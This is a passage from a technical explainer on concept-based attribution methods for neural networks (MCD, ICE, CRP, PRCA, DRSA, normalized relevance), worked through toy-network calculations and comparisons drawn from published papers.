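| (1, 0.9) | −17 | 22 |

The network, the input and the direction (1, 1) are the same in every row.

In the last row, the two concepts are almost parallel. A large part of the activation vector lies along neither direction, so the split needs −17 of one and 20 of the other to reproduce it. LRP-0 has the same problem when it divides by a sum close to zero, and in both cases the problem can't be seen from the total.

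Finding an extra concept can therefore also change the scores of those already found. If (1, 1) is the only concept, it is paired with its complement, (1, −1), and its score is 2. Adding (1, 0) as a second concept lowers the score of (1, 1) to 1.

Projecting the activation vector onto each concept separately can give relevances that don't add up to the vector's total relevance. For example, the projections onto (1, 1) and (1, 0) have relevances of 2 and 6, which add up to 8 instead of the correct total. The advantage of separate projections is that the one onto (1, 1) is the same whatever the other concepts are. Puścian's slides use separate projections and state that MCD assumes perpendicular subspaces. The original method doesn't assume this, so it splits the vector jointly to get the correct total.

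Vielhaben and colleagues tested a perpendicular variant. It takes the subspaces one at a time, starting with the one that covers most of the weight vector, and rotates each new one until it is perpendicular to those before it. The scores then depend on the order of the subspaces instead of on each subspace's partners. Given (1, 1) and (1, 0), the procedure starts with (1, 0) and turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), which yields the neuron scores of 6 and −1. Starting with (1, 1) would give 2 and 3.

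On real images, the perpendicular variant usually left only one concept with much relevance. Forcing overlapping concepts to be perpendicular leaves the first one with everything they share. For a photograph of a golden retriever, the perpendicular variant didn't separate the head from the fur, while the unconstrained version did.

### How much of the class the concepts cover

The score η measures how much of the class's weight vector lies in the span of the concepts. If w⊥ is the part of w in the orthogonal complement, then

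η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|².

With (1, 1) as the only concept, the toy weight vector (2, −1) splits into (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5). The squared lengths are 0.5 and 4.5, so η = 1 − 4.5/5 = 0.1. Yet the concept's relevance is 2, or 40% of the output.

These figures differ because η depends only on the weights, while relevance also depends on how far the activation vector extends in each direction. For the input (1, 2), the same concept contributes 1.5 of an output of 6, or 25%. For (2, 0), the activation vector is (2, 2), and the concept contributes the whole output of 2. Its η is 0.1 for every input. Similarly, an η of 0.5 doesn't mean that the concepts explain half of a prediction. In the police-van example, η was 0.5, but the named concepts' contributions added up to more than the whole logit (apart from the bias) because the complement's contribution was negative.

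An uninformative explanation can also easily have a high η. If the only concept is the weight vector w itself, η is 1 and the concept receives the entire logit for every input, because anything perpendicular to w has no effect on the output. The explanation then only attributes the "police van" prediction to the network's police-van direction.

MCD also assigns each concept a global relevance for the class, based on the length of that concept's piece of w. The squared lengths, as fractions of |w|², add up to η only when the concepts are perpendicular. With concepts along (1, 1) and (1, 0), for example, the weight vector splits into (−1, −1) and (3, 0), whose squared lengths are 2 and 9, while |w|² is 5. The pieces partly cancel, so one needs the angles between the concepts to interpret their global scores.

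Values of η vary widely between models. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", Vielhaben and colleagues measured 0.89 for an older ResNet-50, 0.84 for the transformer Swin-T, and 0.49 for a ResNet-50 with updated training. Over all ten classes they studied, the updated ResNet-50 had a lower η with 30 concepts than the older one did with three. Its feature space may have a richer structure, as they conclude, but the same numbers would also result if its class weights relied more on directions in which the activations vary little, which clustering and PCA tend to miss.

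### Shapley values without sampling

Consider a game in which the players are the concepts, including the complement. The payoff of a coalition S is the output that its pieces produce, without the bias:

v(S) = Σ φ^l·w, summed over the concepts l in S.

Adding concept l to any coalition raises the payoff by φ^l·w. The concept's Shapley value is therefore exactly r^l, as Vielhaben and colleagues point out, and can be computed without sampling.

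If the players in the toy network are (1, 1) and (1, 0), their payoffs are 1 and 4 separately and 5 together. They have no surplus to share, unlike the network's inputs, because no ReLU separates the last hidden layer from the logit. For the same reason, three simpler ways to score a concept also give r^l: adding it to an empty vector, removing it from the full one, and multiplying its coordinates by the gradient. Kůr and colleagues prove that these methods all agree whenever the rest of the network is linear apart from a constant. This condition fails at earlier layers, which need other methods.

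The result assumes that an absent concept's piece is zero. With a different baseline, one first subtracts the baseline's pieces. For example, the toy input (1, 1) has activation vector (2, 0) and output 4. With this input as the baseline, the concept (1, 1) gets the whole difference of 1, and the concept (1, −1) gets nothing.

Setting a concept's component to zero can also leave an activation vector that no input can produce. Removing the piece (2, 2) from (3, 1) leaves (1, −1), but a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The linear head still assigns this vector a value of 3. The same problem arises in the dispute over marginal Shapley values, where the impossible vectors are inputs rather than hidden activations. The arithmetic still holds, but r^l is less convincing as a measure of what the network would lose if the concept were missing from the photograph.

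Shapley's axioms determine how to divide a prediction among a given set of players, which here are the concepts. A different basis gives a different set of players, so the axioms don't help choose the concepts.

### Random concepts also add up

The derivation of r^l does not depend on the clustering. For example, the arbitrarily chosen directions (1, 5) and (1, −2) split the toy output into −3 and 8, which again add up to 5. Kůr and colleagues state that, in general, the scores are complete if the pieces rebuild the activation vector exactly and the head is linear. Including the complement guarantees that the pieces rebuild it. They note that their guarantees do not cover what the concepts mean, which has to be evaluated separately.

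Completeness of this kind has some value because the part of the prediction that the named concepts miss still appears in the explanation, as the complement's relevance. If the complement's score is large, the named concepts don't fully account for the prediction. Readers have to look at that score itself, since they can't work it out from the total.

Random subspaces provide a useful baseline for η. A random subspace with d of a layer's F dimensions contains, on average, a fraction d/F of the squared length of any fixed vector. Vielhaben and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 concepts with 44.2 dimensions each to reach an η of 0.5. Random subspaces with the same total, about 212 of 2,048 dimensions, would average an η of about 0.10. They would also account for about a tenth of a typical logit, and the complement would account for the rest.

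The discovered subspaces contain about five times as much of the weight vector as expected by chance. This is evidence that the search finds directions the classifier uses, but not that it finds the right concepts, because η depends only on the subspaces' combined span. Shuffling the 212 basis vectors into five new groups would change the five concept scores but leave η, the complement's relevance and the total the same. The completeness relation therefore gives no reason to prefer the original grouping.

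Some experiments test importance scores by deleting concepts in order of importance, setting their coefficients to zero. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) proves that at the last hidden layer, several standard scores, including gradient times input, give the best possible order for any given set of concept directions, even random ones. The test therefore measures how well the concepts are ranked, but not whether they were worth ranking. Deleting the corresponding regions of the photograph is more informative, because the network then has to process a changed image.

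Knowing that a set of concepts reconstructs the activations well doesn't help much either. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn, where "grass" may account for much of the activation vector while hardly affecting the prediction. Relevance scores handle this case, since a piece perpendicular to w gets zero, but they can't rule out a concept that is an arbitrary slice of the relevant directions.

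A better test of the search is whether it finds the same concepts in different data. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from separate sets of 1,000 images, matched the concepts across sets and compared their directions. Lower scores mean more stable concepts. On a ResNet-50, k-means scored 0.08, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds activations by adding up non-negative parts, scored 0.14, and PCA scored 0.38. PCA had the lowest reconstruction error of the three but the least stable concepts. Fel and colleagues didn't test sparse subspace clustering.

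A subspace that clearly encodes a concept may not be the only one that does. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, studied how the language model BERT represents gender in short biographies. They measured how well a classifier could predict gender from a subspace and from everything outside it. Logistic regression and a method called LEACE both found subspaces that predicted gender as well as the full activation vector did. Little information about gender remained outside the LEACE subspace, but a new classifier could still predict gender well from what was outside the logistic-regression subspace.

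The information about gender is redundant, so the label "gender" can fit two subspaces equally well. Similarly, in an MCD explanation, a concept called "wheels" might leave some of what the network encodes about wheels in the complement. Naowarat and colleagues could check for such leakage because they had labels for the concept they were looking for. MCD has no labels, so someone has to supply them before running the same check.

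People's ability to name a concept is weaker evidence than it seems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested a related way of finding concepts, the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large collection of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. The paper compared autoencoders trained normally with others trained with components held at or near random values. On activations from language models, the restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the normal ones 0.90. When the task was to edit what the model had encoded, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

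Some of the restricted autoencoders were less random than this suggests. In one version, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. Still, the result shows that a nearly random basis can score highly. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

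An MCD explanation would be better supported if the same subspaces emerged from new images, if random subspaces of equal size did worse, and if changing the thing a concept is named after changed that concept's relevance. These need to be tested separately, because concept relevances that add up to the prediction don't establish any of them.

### ICE

MCD grew out of an earlier method called Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), which uses one direction per concept. In the version that Kůr and colleagues describe, ICE collects the feature vectors of one class and applies NMF to them. Each concept is a direction u with no negative entries, and each feature vector is approximately a sum of these directions with non-negative coefficients. A concept's contribution is its average coefficient over the image, multiplied by u·w.

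This is the same formula as r^l for a one-dimensional concept. With (1, 1) and (1, 0), ICE would also split the toy output into 1 and 4. ICE and MCD differ in how they treat the part that the concepts don't capture. If (1, 1) is the only concept, the closest ICE can get to (3, 1) is (2, 2), which contributes 2. ICE's scores add up to the logit of this approximated vector, so they leave out the other 3 units of the output. MCD reports those 3 units as the relevance of the complement.

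Kůr and colleagues prove that the typical gap between the two logits is at most |w| times the typical reconstruction error. In their experiments with a ResNet-50, which included NMF and PCA, the actual gap before the final layer was about a quarter of this limit. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the output.

Vielhaben and colleagues report that ICE needed far more concepts than MCD to reach an η of 0.5:

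| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCD with sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| ICE with PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that multi-dimensional concepts make explanations more concise, and an explanation with five parts is easier to read than one with 147. But ICE ranks first in the last column, which multiplies the averages in the other two. PCA covers half of the weight vector with the fewest dimensions, and MCD needs fewer concepts because each one is a bundle of 44 directions. Having fewer concepts is a gain only if the directions in each bundle belong together. The k-means version needs even fewer concepts, but they found these very broad and hard to tell apart.

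The table includes the PCA version of ICE, which forces concepts to be perpendicular, but not the NMF version, which doesn't. Fel and colleagues judged NMF the best compromise of the three methods they tested. Without it in the table, it is hard to tell how much of MCD's advantage comes from using several dimensions and how much from allowing concepts to overlap.

### Starting from regions that people recognise

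MCD clusters feature vectors from a coarse grid, so its concepts can be blocky and hard to name. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) introduced HU-MCD, which changes the first stage of MCD by using the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to outline the objects and parts in an image. From 400 training photographs per class, they took the finest available segments that covered at least 1% of the image.

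Each segment then passes through the classifier on its own. The researchers feed in a mask along with the image, and later layers discard values that come only from the masked area. This avoids cutting out the segment and filling the rest with grey, which would create shapes and colours that the network might react to. The usual way of handling the edges can wipe out the shape of a small object such as a tyre, so they start masking only after the first convolutional layer. For segments larger than a quarter of the image, they shrink the mask, because the hole in a background can otherwise reveal the object's outline.

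The remaining steps (sparse subspace clustering, PCA and the orthogonal complement) follow MCD. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per image, and according to the paper's supplement, only clusters with more than 50 segments count as concepts. For the class "tailed frog", one of the concepts was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. This concept's relevance indicates how much the classifier relies on the hands.

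The relevance formula and the guarantee are unchanged, but they now apply to each segment separately. A segment's concept scores add up to the logit (again without the bias) that the network computes from that segment alone. The segments' logits need not add up to the logit for the whole photograph, because the earlier layers are not linear. Likewise, the toy network's outputs for x1 alone and x2 alone don't add up to its output for both.

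Vielhaben and colleagues avoided steering MCD towards concepts that people find natural, arguing that this can make a model look more interpretable than it is. They also criticised an earlier method for starting from segments chosen without reference to the model. Both objections could be made to HU-MCD, since SAM learned from outlines that people had drawn. But the classifier still determines which segments are similar, and the complement still contains whatever the concepts leave out. If a network relied on a texture that runs across every object, SAM would divide it among them, and a reader could easily conclude that the network relied on wheels and windows.

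## How can relevance be propagated through concept subspaces?

A single LRP backward pass can link MCD's concept scores to LRP's pixel scores, because it crosses the hidden layers on its way to the input. If the pass keeps only the relevance that runs through one concept, the map at the input shows how much each pixel contributes to the prediction through that concept.

### One channel at a time

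Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues built concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method behind the three faces described at the start, on this idea. Its concepts are the channels of a convolutional layer. A channel holds the outputs of one filter, a small pattern detector that the layer applies at every position in the image. CRP works as follows:

1. Run LRP from the chosen class down to the hidden layer.
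2. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions, which gives the channel's score.
3. Pick one channel, set the relevance of all the others to zero, and continue LRP down to the input.

In the toy network, the two hidden neurons can play the part of channels. The LRP-0 calculation has already produced all the numbers:

| | Through neuron 1 | Through neuron 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
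| x1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| x2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The ordinary score of 2 for x1 consists of 4 units for the output and 2 against it. The row totals match the ordinary LRP scores under any LRP rule, because every rule multiplies the incoming relevance by factors that the forward pass has fixed. Sending two portions back separately and adding the results therefore gives the same scores as sending them back together. The column totals match the channel scores only if the rules below the hidden layer conserve relevance.

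To learn what a channel detects, people usually look at the images that activate it most. CRP's alternative, relevance maximisation, picks the images where the channel is most relevant to a chosen class. The two methods can select completely different images. In the toy network, the inputs that activate neuron 2 most are the ones where it lowers the output most.

Achtibat and colleagues give an example with four channels that all respond to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Someone who looked only at the activations would have thought the channels were interchangeable.

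*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) extended CRP to models that locate objects. For a detected object, the backward pass starts from the class score of its bounding box. For a segmented image, it starts from all the pixels the model assigned to the class. One example image shows a horse and rider at a hurdle. The most active channels in such an image may respond to the rider, or to something the model did not use. Selecting channels by their relevance to "horse" instead identified one that responds to vertical bars, and its relevance map highlighted the hurdle.

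CRP is still in use. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies it to models for disaster response. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that takes DNA sequences as input. The concepts are the network's filters, and the maps show which bases contribute to the output for a given cell type through a given filter.

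All this assumes that one channel encodes one concept. CRP mixes concepts that share a channel and splits a concept that is spread over many channels. Dreyer and colleagues note that directions could replace channels. That requires a way to send relevance through a direction, which is not a unit of the network.

### A virtual layer

Chormai and colleagues solve this by adding units that represent the concepts. Let U_k be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span concept subspace k. The product h_k = U_kᵀa lists the dot products of the activation vector with these columns, which are its coordinates in the subspace. Multiplying by U_k turns the coordinates back into a vector, the projection of a onto the subspace. If the subspaces are perpendicular to one another and together fill the layer, the projections add up to the original vector:

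a′ = Σ_k U_k·U_kᵀ·a = U·Uᵀ·a = a

Here U is the matrix with all the blocks U_k side by side. The network computes exactly what it did before, but relevance now has to pass through the coordinates h_k.

Suppose LRP has reached a′ and given its entries the relevances R_j. Concept k contributes (U_k·h_k)_j to entry j, so by LRP-0 it receives

R_k = Σ_j [(U_k·h_k)_j / a_j]·R_j

The ratio R_j / a_j is the entry c_j of the context vector. Substituting it gives

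R_k = (U_kᵀa)ᵀ(U_kᵀc)

The relevance of a concept is thus the dot product of two projections onto its subspace, one of the activations a and one of the model's response to them, c. For a single direction u of length 1, this is (u·a)(u·c). In the toy network, a = (3, 1) and c = (2, −1), so the direction of (1, 1) has relevance (4/√2)·(1/√2) = 2 and the direction of (1, −1) has relevance (2/√2)·(3/√2) = 3.

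MCD computes its scores the same way, but uses the class's weight vector w in place of c. This vector exists only at the last hidden layer, whereas LRP provides a context vector at any layer.

The concept scores also depend on the choice of LRP rule. If the step from the output to the hidden neurons uses the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, the neurons receive relevances of 5 and 0, and c becomes (5/3, 0). The two concepts then score 3.33 and 1.67, which reverses their order.

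Even with LRP-0, the scores can differ from MCD's. The ratio R_j / a_j is undefined when a neuron outputs zero, so Chormai and colleagues set c_j to zero there. For the toy input (1, 2), the activation vector is (3, 0) and c is (2, 0) instead of (2, −1). LRP gives the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) scores of 3 each, while MCD gives them 1.5 and 4.5. Both pairs sum to 6. The scores differ because the projections onto the two directions have second entries of 1.5 and −1.5. MCD multiplies both entries by the weight of −1, but LRP multiplies them by 0 because they sum to the second neuron's activation, which is 0.

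### Why the sum survives

Conservation follows from the fact that U·Uᵀ is the identity matrix:

Σ_k R_k = Σ_k aᵀ·U_k·U_kᵀ·c = aᵀ·(U·Uᵀ)·c = aᵀc = Σ_j a_j·c_j = Σ_j R_j

The concepts together receive what the neurons had, whatever the subspaces are.

The proof works for any invertible matrix B. If the columns of B are perpendicular and have length 1, its inverse is its transpose. The virtual layer computes the coordinates B⁻¹a, then multiplies them by B to rebuild a. For example, if the columns of B are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the coordinates of (3, 1) are 2 and 1, and the dot products of the columns with c are also 2 and 1. Multiplying each coordinate by the matching dot product gives relevances of 4 and 1, which is how MCD splits the output between these directions.

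Perpendicular subspaces also guarantee that no concept gets a negative score when the model's response c is a positive multiple of the activations a, because each R_k is then a positive multiple of the squared length of a projection of a. This can fail if the subspaces are not perpendicular. For example, if a and c are both (1, 3), then a = −2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1), and the two directions score −2 and 12, even though neither activation contributes negatively to the output.

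When concept directions aren't perpendicular, it also matters whether a concept vector is treated as an ingredient of the activation vector or as a detector applied to it. MCD treats it as an ingredient. Chormai and colleagues needed the detector interpretation for a comparison with interpretable basis decomposition, an earlier method whose concept vectors are the weights of trained classifiers. They take the detector's output u_k·a as the coordinate and rebuild the activations with the pseudo-inverse (a generalised inverse), plus a remainder for whatever lies outside the span of the concepts. For the concept vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the toy network, this version gives 9 and −4 instead of 4 and 1, though both pairs sum to 5.

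### Searching for relevant subspaces

MCD's search for subspaces looks only at the activations. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), one of two methods that Chormai and colleagues propose, also uses the context vectors. It looks for the subspace of a chosen dimension d with the highest average relevance:

maximise E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)], subject to UᵀU = I

Here U has only d columns, and E is the average over a set of examples. For each class, the experiments used 10,000 pairs of activation and context vectors, taken from 20 random positions in each of 500 training images.

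For a single direction u, the average relevance is

E[(u·a)(u·c)] = uᵀ·E[acᵀ]·u = ½·uᵀ·Σ·u, where Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

Replacing acᵀ with the average of itself and its transpose makes the matrix symmetric without changing the value. The best u is then the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue.) The best d-dimensional subspace is spanned by the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so PRCA takes one standard calculation. Each direction's average relevance is half its eigenvalue.

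PCA without mean subtraction does the same with E[aaᵀ]. It is the special case of PRCA in which c equals a, so it finds directions where the activations are large, whether or not the output depends on them. The two methods can therefore pick different directions. For example, the toy input (3, −1) has activation vector (2, 4) and output 0. PCA on this input alone picks the direction of the activation vector, (1, 2). The head's output doesn't change along that direction, because 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, so its relevance is 0. PRCA picks the direction of (3, 1), whose relevance is (10/√10)·(5/√10) = 5, and the perpendicular direction has relevance −5.

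The PRCA subspace of the image classifier VGG16 received an average relevance of 13.63 on photographs not used to find it, more than the entire layer's 11.47. The PCA subspace received 1.81. In NFNet, a newer classifier, the PCA subspace had negative relevance.

Part of a layer can be more relevant than the whole because PRCA gathers evidence for the class and leaves the evidence against it in the complement. For a single input, the best direction lies halfway between a and c, and its relevance is (a·c + |a|·|c|)/2. This is never less than the output, and it is positive even when the output is zero, as in the example above. A high PRCA score is therefore unsurprising on the data used for the search, and it is much better evidence if the direction stays relevant on new images.

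Leaving out the evidence against a class can also do harm. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, wanted to train small models to copy only part of a large one, such as its ability to tell breeds of domestic cat apart. They projected the large model's activations onto PRCA subspaces of increasing size. Accuracy levelled off early, with only two of the classes recognised reasonably well, and recovered fully only once the subspace included directions with negative eigenvalues. Their revised objective adds two terms that reward large activations and large responses:

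E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)] + (1/β)·E[|Uᵀa|²] + β·E[|Uᵀc|²]

These terms keep the eigenvalues from becoming negative. As β approaches zero, the activation term dominates and the method reduces to PCA. The revised version also replaces the logit with the margin between the predicted class and the runner-up, since a small model has to reproduce the choice between classes.

### Separating several subspaces

PRCA finds one relevant subspace but doesn't separate the concepts within it. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole layer into K perpendicular subspaces. For each subspace k and example n, it keeps only the positive part of the relevance, R⁺_kn, and combines these values in two stages.

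DRSA takes the root mean square of each subspace's relevance across examples, which gives higher scores to subspaces that are very relevant to a few examples than to those that are moderately relevant to many. Suppose there are two subspaces and two examples. If each subspace has relevance 4 for one example and 0 for the other, both score √(16/2) ≈ 2.83. If every relevance is 2, both score 2.

The search objective averages the square roots of the subspaces' scores and squares the result. This favors balanced scores over putting everything into one subspace. For example, scores of 2 and 2 give 2, but scores of 4 and 0 give 1.

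No formula gives the best solution, so DRSA searches for it step by step. It starts from a random set of perpendicular directions, then alternates between a small step that improves the objective and a correction that makes the directions perpendicular again. Chormai and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds from each of three starting points and kept the best result, which took about ten minutes for a layer with 512 channels. The search can end in a solution that is only locally best.

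With PCA's limitation in mind, they also tested a version of DRSA that uses a in place of c, and it separated the evidence less well. (Under further restrictions, that version becomes independent component analysis, a classic method for separating mixed signals.)

The user chooses the number of subspaces and their sizes. The main experiments used four, each with a quarter of the layer's dimensions, so the "ball" subspace in the basketball example has 128 dimensions. DRSA in this form has no complement, so everything the network uses has to go into one of the four subspaces, even if it fits none of them. For the class "carton", for example, one subspace captured a watermark of Chinese characters that is common in the training photographs, but it also contained other contributions, especially negative ones.

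The search can also cover several classes together. When a search over six kinds of butterfly used eight subspaces, one subspace captured white dots and was relevant to both monarchs and admirals. Another captured the orange and black wing texture of monarchs alone. Separate explanations for each class would not have shown that monarchs and admirals share a concept.

### Inputs and concepts together

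Once each concept has a relevance score, LRP can propagate that score back to the input, as CRP does from a channel. This gives a joint relevance R_pk for every input feature p and concept k.

In the toy network, the direction (1, 1) has a relevance of 2. Neuron 1 contributes 3 of the 4 units in the direction's dot product with the activation vector, so neuron 1 gets 1.5 of the relevance and neuron 2 gets 0.5. Neuron 1 passes 1 to x1 and 0.5 to x2, and neuron 2 passes 1 to x1 and −0.5 to x2. The total is 2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

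The direction (1, −1) has a relevance of 3, of which neuron 1 gets 4.5 and neuron 2 gets −1.5. Here x1 receives 3 and −3, while x2 receives 1.5 twice. The joint relevances are:

| | Concept (1, 1) | Concept (1, −1) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The separation is perfect because each input moves the activations along only one of the two directions. When the neurons themselves were the concepts, each input contributed through both neurons. The row totals are the same in both cases.

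Chormai and colleagues distinguish two conservation laws for such tables. The weak law requires only that all the entries add up to the output:

Σ_p Σ_k R_pk = f(x)

The strong law requires each row to add up to the feature's ordinary score:

Σ_k R_pk = R_p for every feature p

Under the strong law, the concept maps add up to the original heatmap. Under the weak law alone, their sum may differ from the heatmap they are meant to explain. Gradient times input and LRP satisfy the strong law under mild conditions. LRP needs one more backward pass for each additional concept.

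### Why Shapley values need an approximation

PRCA and DRSA depend on the form R_k = (U_kᵀa)ᵀ(U_kᵀc), where the context vector c is the same for every choice of subspaces. Shapley values don't have this form. Computing a concept's Shapley value requires running the rest of the network on every coalition of concepts, and changing the subspaces changes all of those runs.

The toy network gives a counterexample if we treat its two inputs as the layer to be divided. For the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the Shapley values at (2, 1) are 2.5 and 2.5. Only the context vector c = (1.25, 2.5) reproduces them. For the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the input splits into (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The network outputs 6 for the first piece and −1 for the second, which sum to the full output of 5, so the Shapley values are 6 and −1. But the same c gives 5.625 and −0.625, so no single c reproduces the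 Shapley values for both pairs of directions.

Chormai and colleagues accept this error. They compute Shapley values for the neurons, or for whole channels to save time, and divide them by the activations to get a context vector. They then use LRP-0 for the last step to the concepts. In the example, this would give 5.625 and −0.625.

Going on to the pixels needs another shortcut. An exact calculation would hide some patches of the image, recompute the concept's Shapley value from many runs on coalitions of concepts, and repeat this for every coalition of patches. Instead, they freeze c at its value for the full image and let only the activations change:

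R̂_k(x) = (U_kᵀa(x))ᵀ(U_kᵀc), with c held constant

The Shapley values of R̂_k then serve as the joint relevances. They satisfy the weak law if the network and the hidden layer are zero at the baseline, but they do not in general satisfy the strong law.

Freezing c can assign relevance to an input that doesn't affect the output. Let a1 = x1 + x2, a2 = x2 and y = ReLU(a1 − a2), with inputs that are never negative. The output is just x1, so at (1, 1) the ordinary Shapley values of the inputs are 1 and 0. The activations are (2, 1), and their Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, which gives c = (0.75, −0.5). With c frozen, the relevances of all the concepts sum to 0.75·(x1 + x2) − 0.5·x2 = 0.75·x1 + 0.25·x2. The rows of the table therefore sum to 0.75 and 0.25, whatever the concepts are. The total is still 1, but x2 receives a quarter of it.

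Integrated gradients has the required form, with the average gradient along the path as its context vector. In practice, it still doesn't satisfy the strong law, because Chormai and colleagues use the same shortcut to avoid a nested integral.

### Relevance for neurons in several layers

CRP can filter relevance in more than one layer at once, but it is a procedure without a definition of the quantity it computes. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) start from a definition in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*. The basic unit is a walk, a path through the network that visits one neuron in every layer. A walk's relevance is the product of the shares that LRP passes along it, scaled so that the relevances of all walks sum to 1.

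The toy network has four walks. Dividing the entries of the CRP table by 5 gives 0.8 for the walk from x1 through neuron 1, 0.4 from x2 through neuron 1, −0.4 from x1 through neuron 2, and 0.2 from x2 through neuron 2.

The relevance of any set of neurons is the sum of the relevances of the walks that pass through it, much as the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Neuron 1 has a relevance of 1.2 and neuron 2 has −0.2. Conditional relevance is similarly analogous to conditional probability. The fraction of neuron 1's relevance that comes from x1 is 0.8/1.2 = 2/3. Unlike probabilities, relevances can be negative, so these fractions can fall outside the range 0 to 1. For neuron 2, the fraction that comes from x1 is −0.4/−0.2 = 2.

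In these terms, an ordinary LRP score is the joint relevance of an input and the output, and a CRP score is the joint relevance of an input, a channel and the output. Under this definition, the most relevant combination need not contain the most relevant parts. In the toy network, for example, x2 is the more relevant input, but the most relevant walk starts at x1. Xiong and colleagues point out that searching for important channels layer by layer can therefore miss the most relevant combination.

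They tested joint relevance against a quantity based on removal. For two sets of neurons A and B in different layers, it is

f − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without both)

In the toy network, this equals the walk's relevance (before scaling) for three of the four walks. For the walk from x1 through neuron 2, it is −1 instead of −2, because neuron 2 switches off when x1 is absent. For pairs of channels in VGG16, the correlation between the two quantities was 0.53, while adding the channels' separate relevances gave almost zero. For groups of neurons found by clustering, the advantage was small, 0.40 against 0.33. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for pairs of hidden neurons but 0.45 for triples that included an input pixel.

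The scaling is meant to make scores comparable between layers. At every step, it divides the shares that a neuron passes down by their sum, so each layer's total stays at 1. Xiong and colleagues demonstrate the benefit on a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. The correct answer depended only on step 80 of 100. They used an αβ-rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which increases relevance by half at every step back in time. The early steps received enormous scores until scaling was applied, after which step 80 scored highest. The demonstration is a little contrived, since a rule that conserves relevance would also have prevented this growth. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that most common rules are already at least approximately normalised.

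A constant total doesn't make the individual scores right, either. With α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ-rule gave the toy inputs scores of 3.33 and 11.67, which sum to 15. Scaling each neuron's shares brings the total back to 5, but the scores become −3.33 and 8.33, so the score for x1 changes sign. Scaling the shares in LRP-ε the same way cancels the stabiliser and restores LRP-0, with its unstable scores.

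The definition also requires the contributions to every neuron to sum to a positive number. Neuron 2 violates this condition at the toy input (1, 2), which is harmless because no relevance reaches an inactive neuron. The condition matters more for concept subspaces. A walk could include the units of a virtual layer like any others, but their coordinates are often negative. For the input (2, −1), the activation vector (1, 3) has a coordinate of −√2 along (1, −1), so one would have to reverse the direction to meet the condition.

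Joint relevance counts every walk once in each layer, so it doesn't divide the output among all the neurons of a network. Xiong and colleagues therefore sketch a second measure, which splits each walk's relevance equally among the neurons it passes through. In the toy network, neuron 1 gets 0.4, the output neuron gets 1/3, and the scores of all five units sum to 1. They suggest using this measure to divide a prediction among circuits, which are groups of neurons that work together across layers, but have so far tested it only in a preliminary comparison.

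## What if the layers after the concepts are not linear?

At the last hidden layer, several ways of scoring a concept give the same result, because the head only adds up the concepts' contributions. Concepts in earlier layers have ReLUs, attention or normalisation above them, so the methods can give different scores even when there are only two concepts.

Suppose two concepts contribute 2 and 3 to a head that subtracts 4 from their sum and applies a ReLU:

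y = ReLU(2 + 3 − 4) = 1

Neither contribution reaches 4 on its own, so the output is zero unless both concepts are present. With zero standing for absence, the scores are:

| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing each concept in turn | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Inserting each concept alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| LRP-0 | 2 | 3 | 5, with −4 for the bias |
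| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Removal scores add up to twice the output, because removing either concept loses all of it. Insertion gives both concepts a score of zero. Gradient times input multiplies each contribution by the slope at the actual input, which is 1, and leaves out the 4 units needed to reach the threshold. LRP-0 gives the concepts the same scores as gradient times input but assigns those 4 units to the bias.

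The Shapley calculation gives the whole output to whichever concept is added second, so each gets 0.5 on average. Integrated gradients raises both contributions from zero together. Their sum passes 4 only after 80% of the path, so the average slope is 0.2, and each concept gets 0.2 times its contribution. Both methods are complete, but only integrated gradients gives concept 2 a larger share than concept 1.

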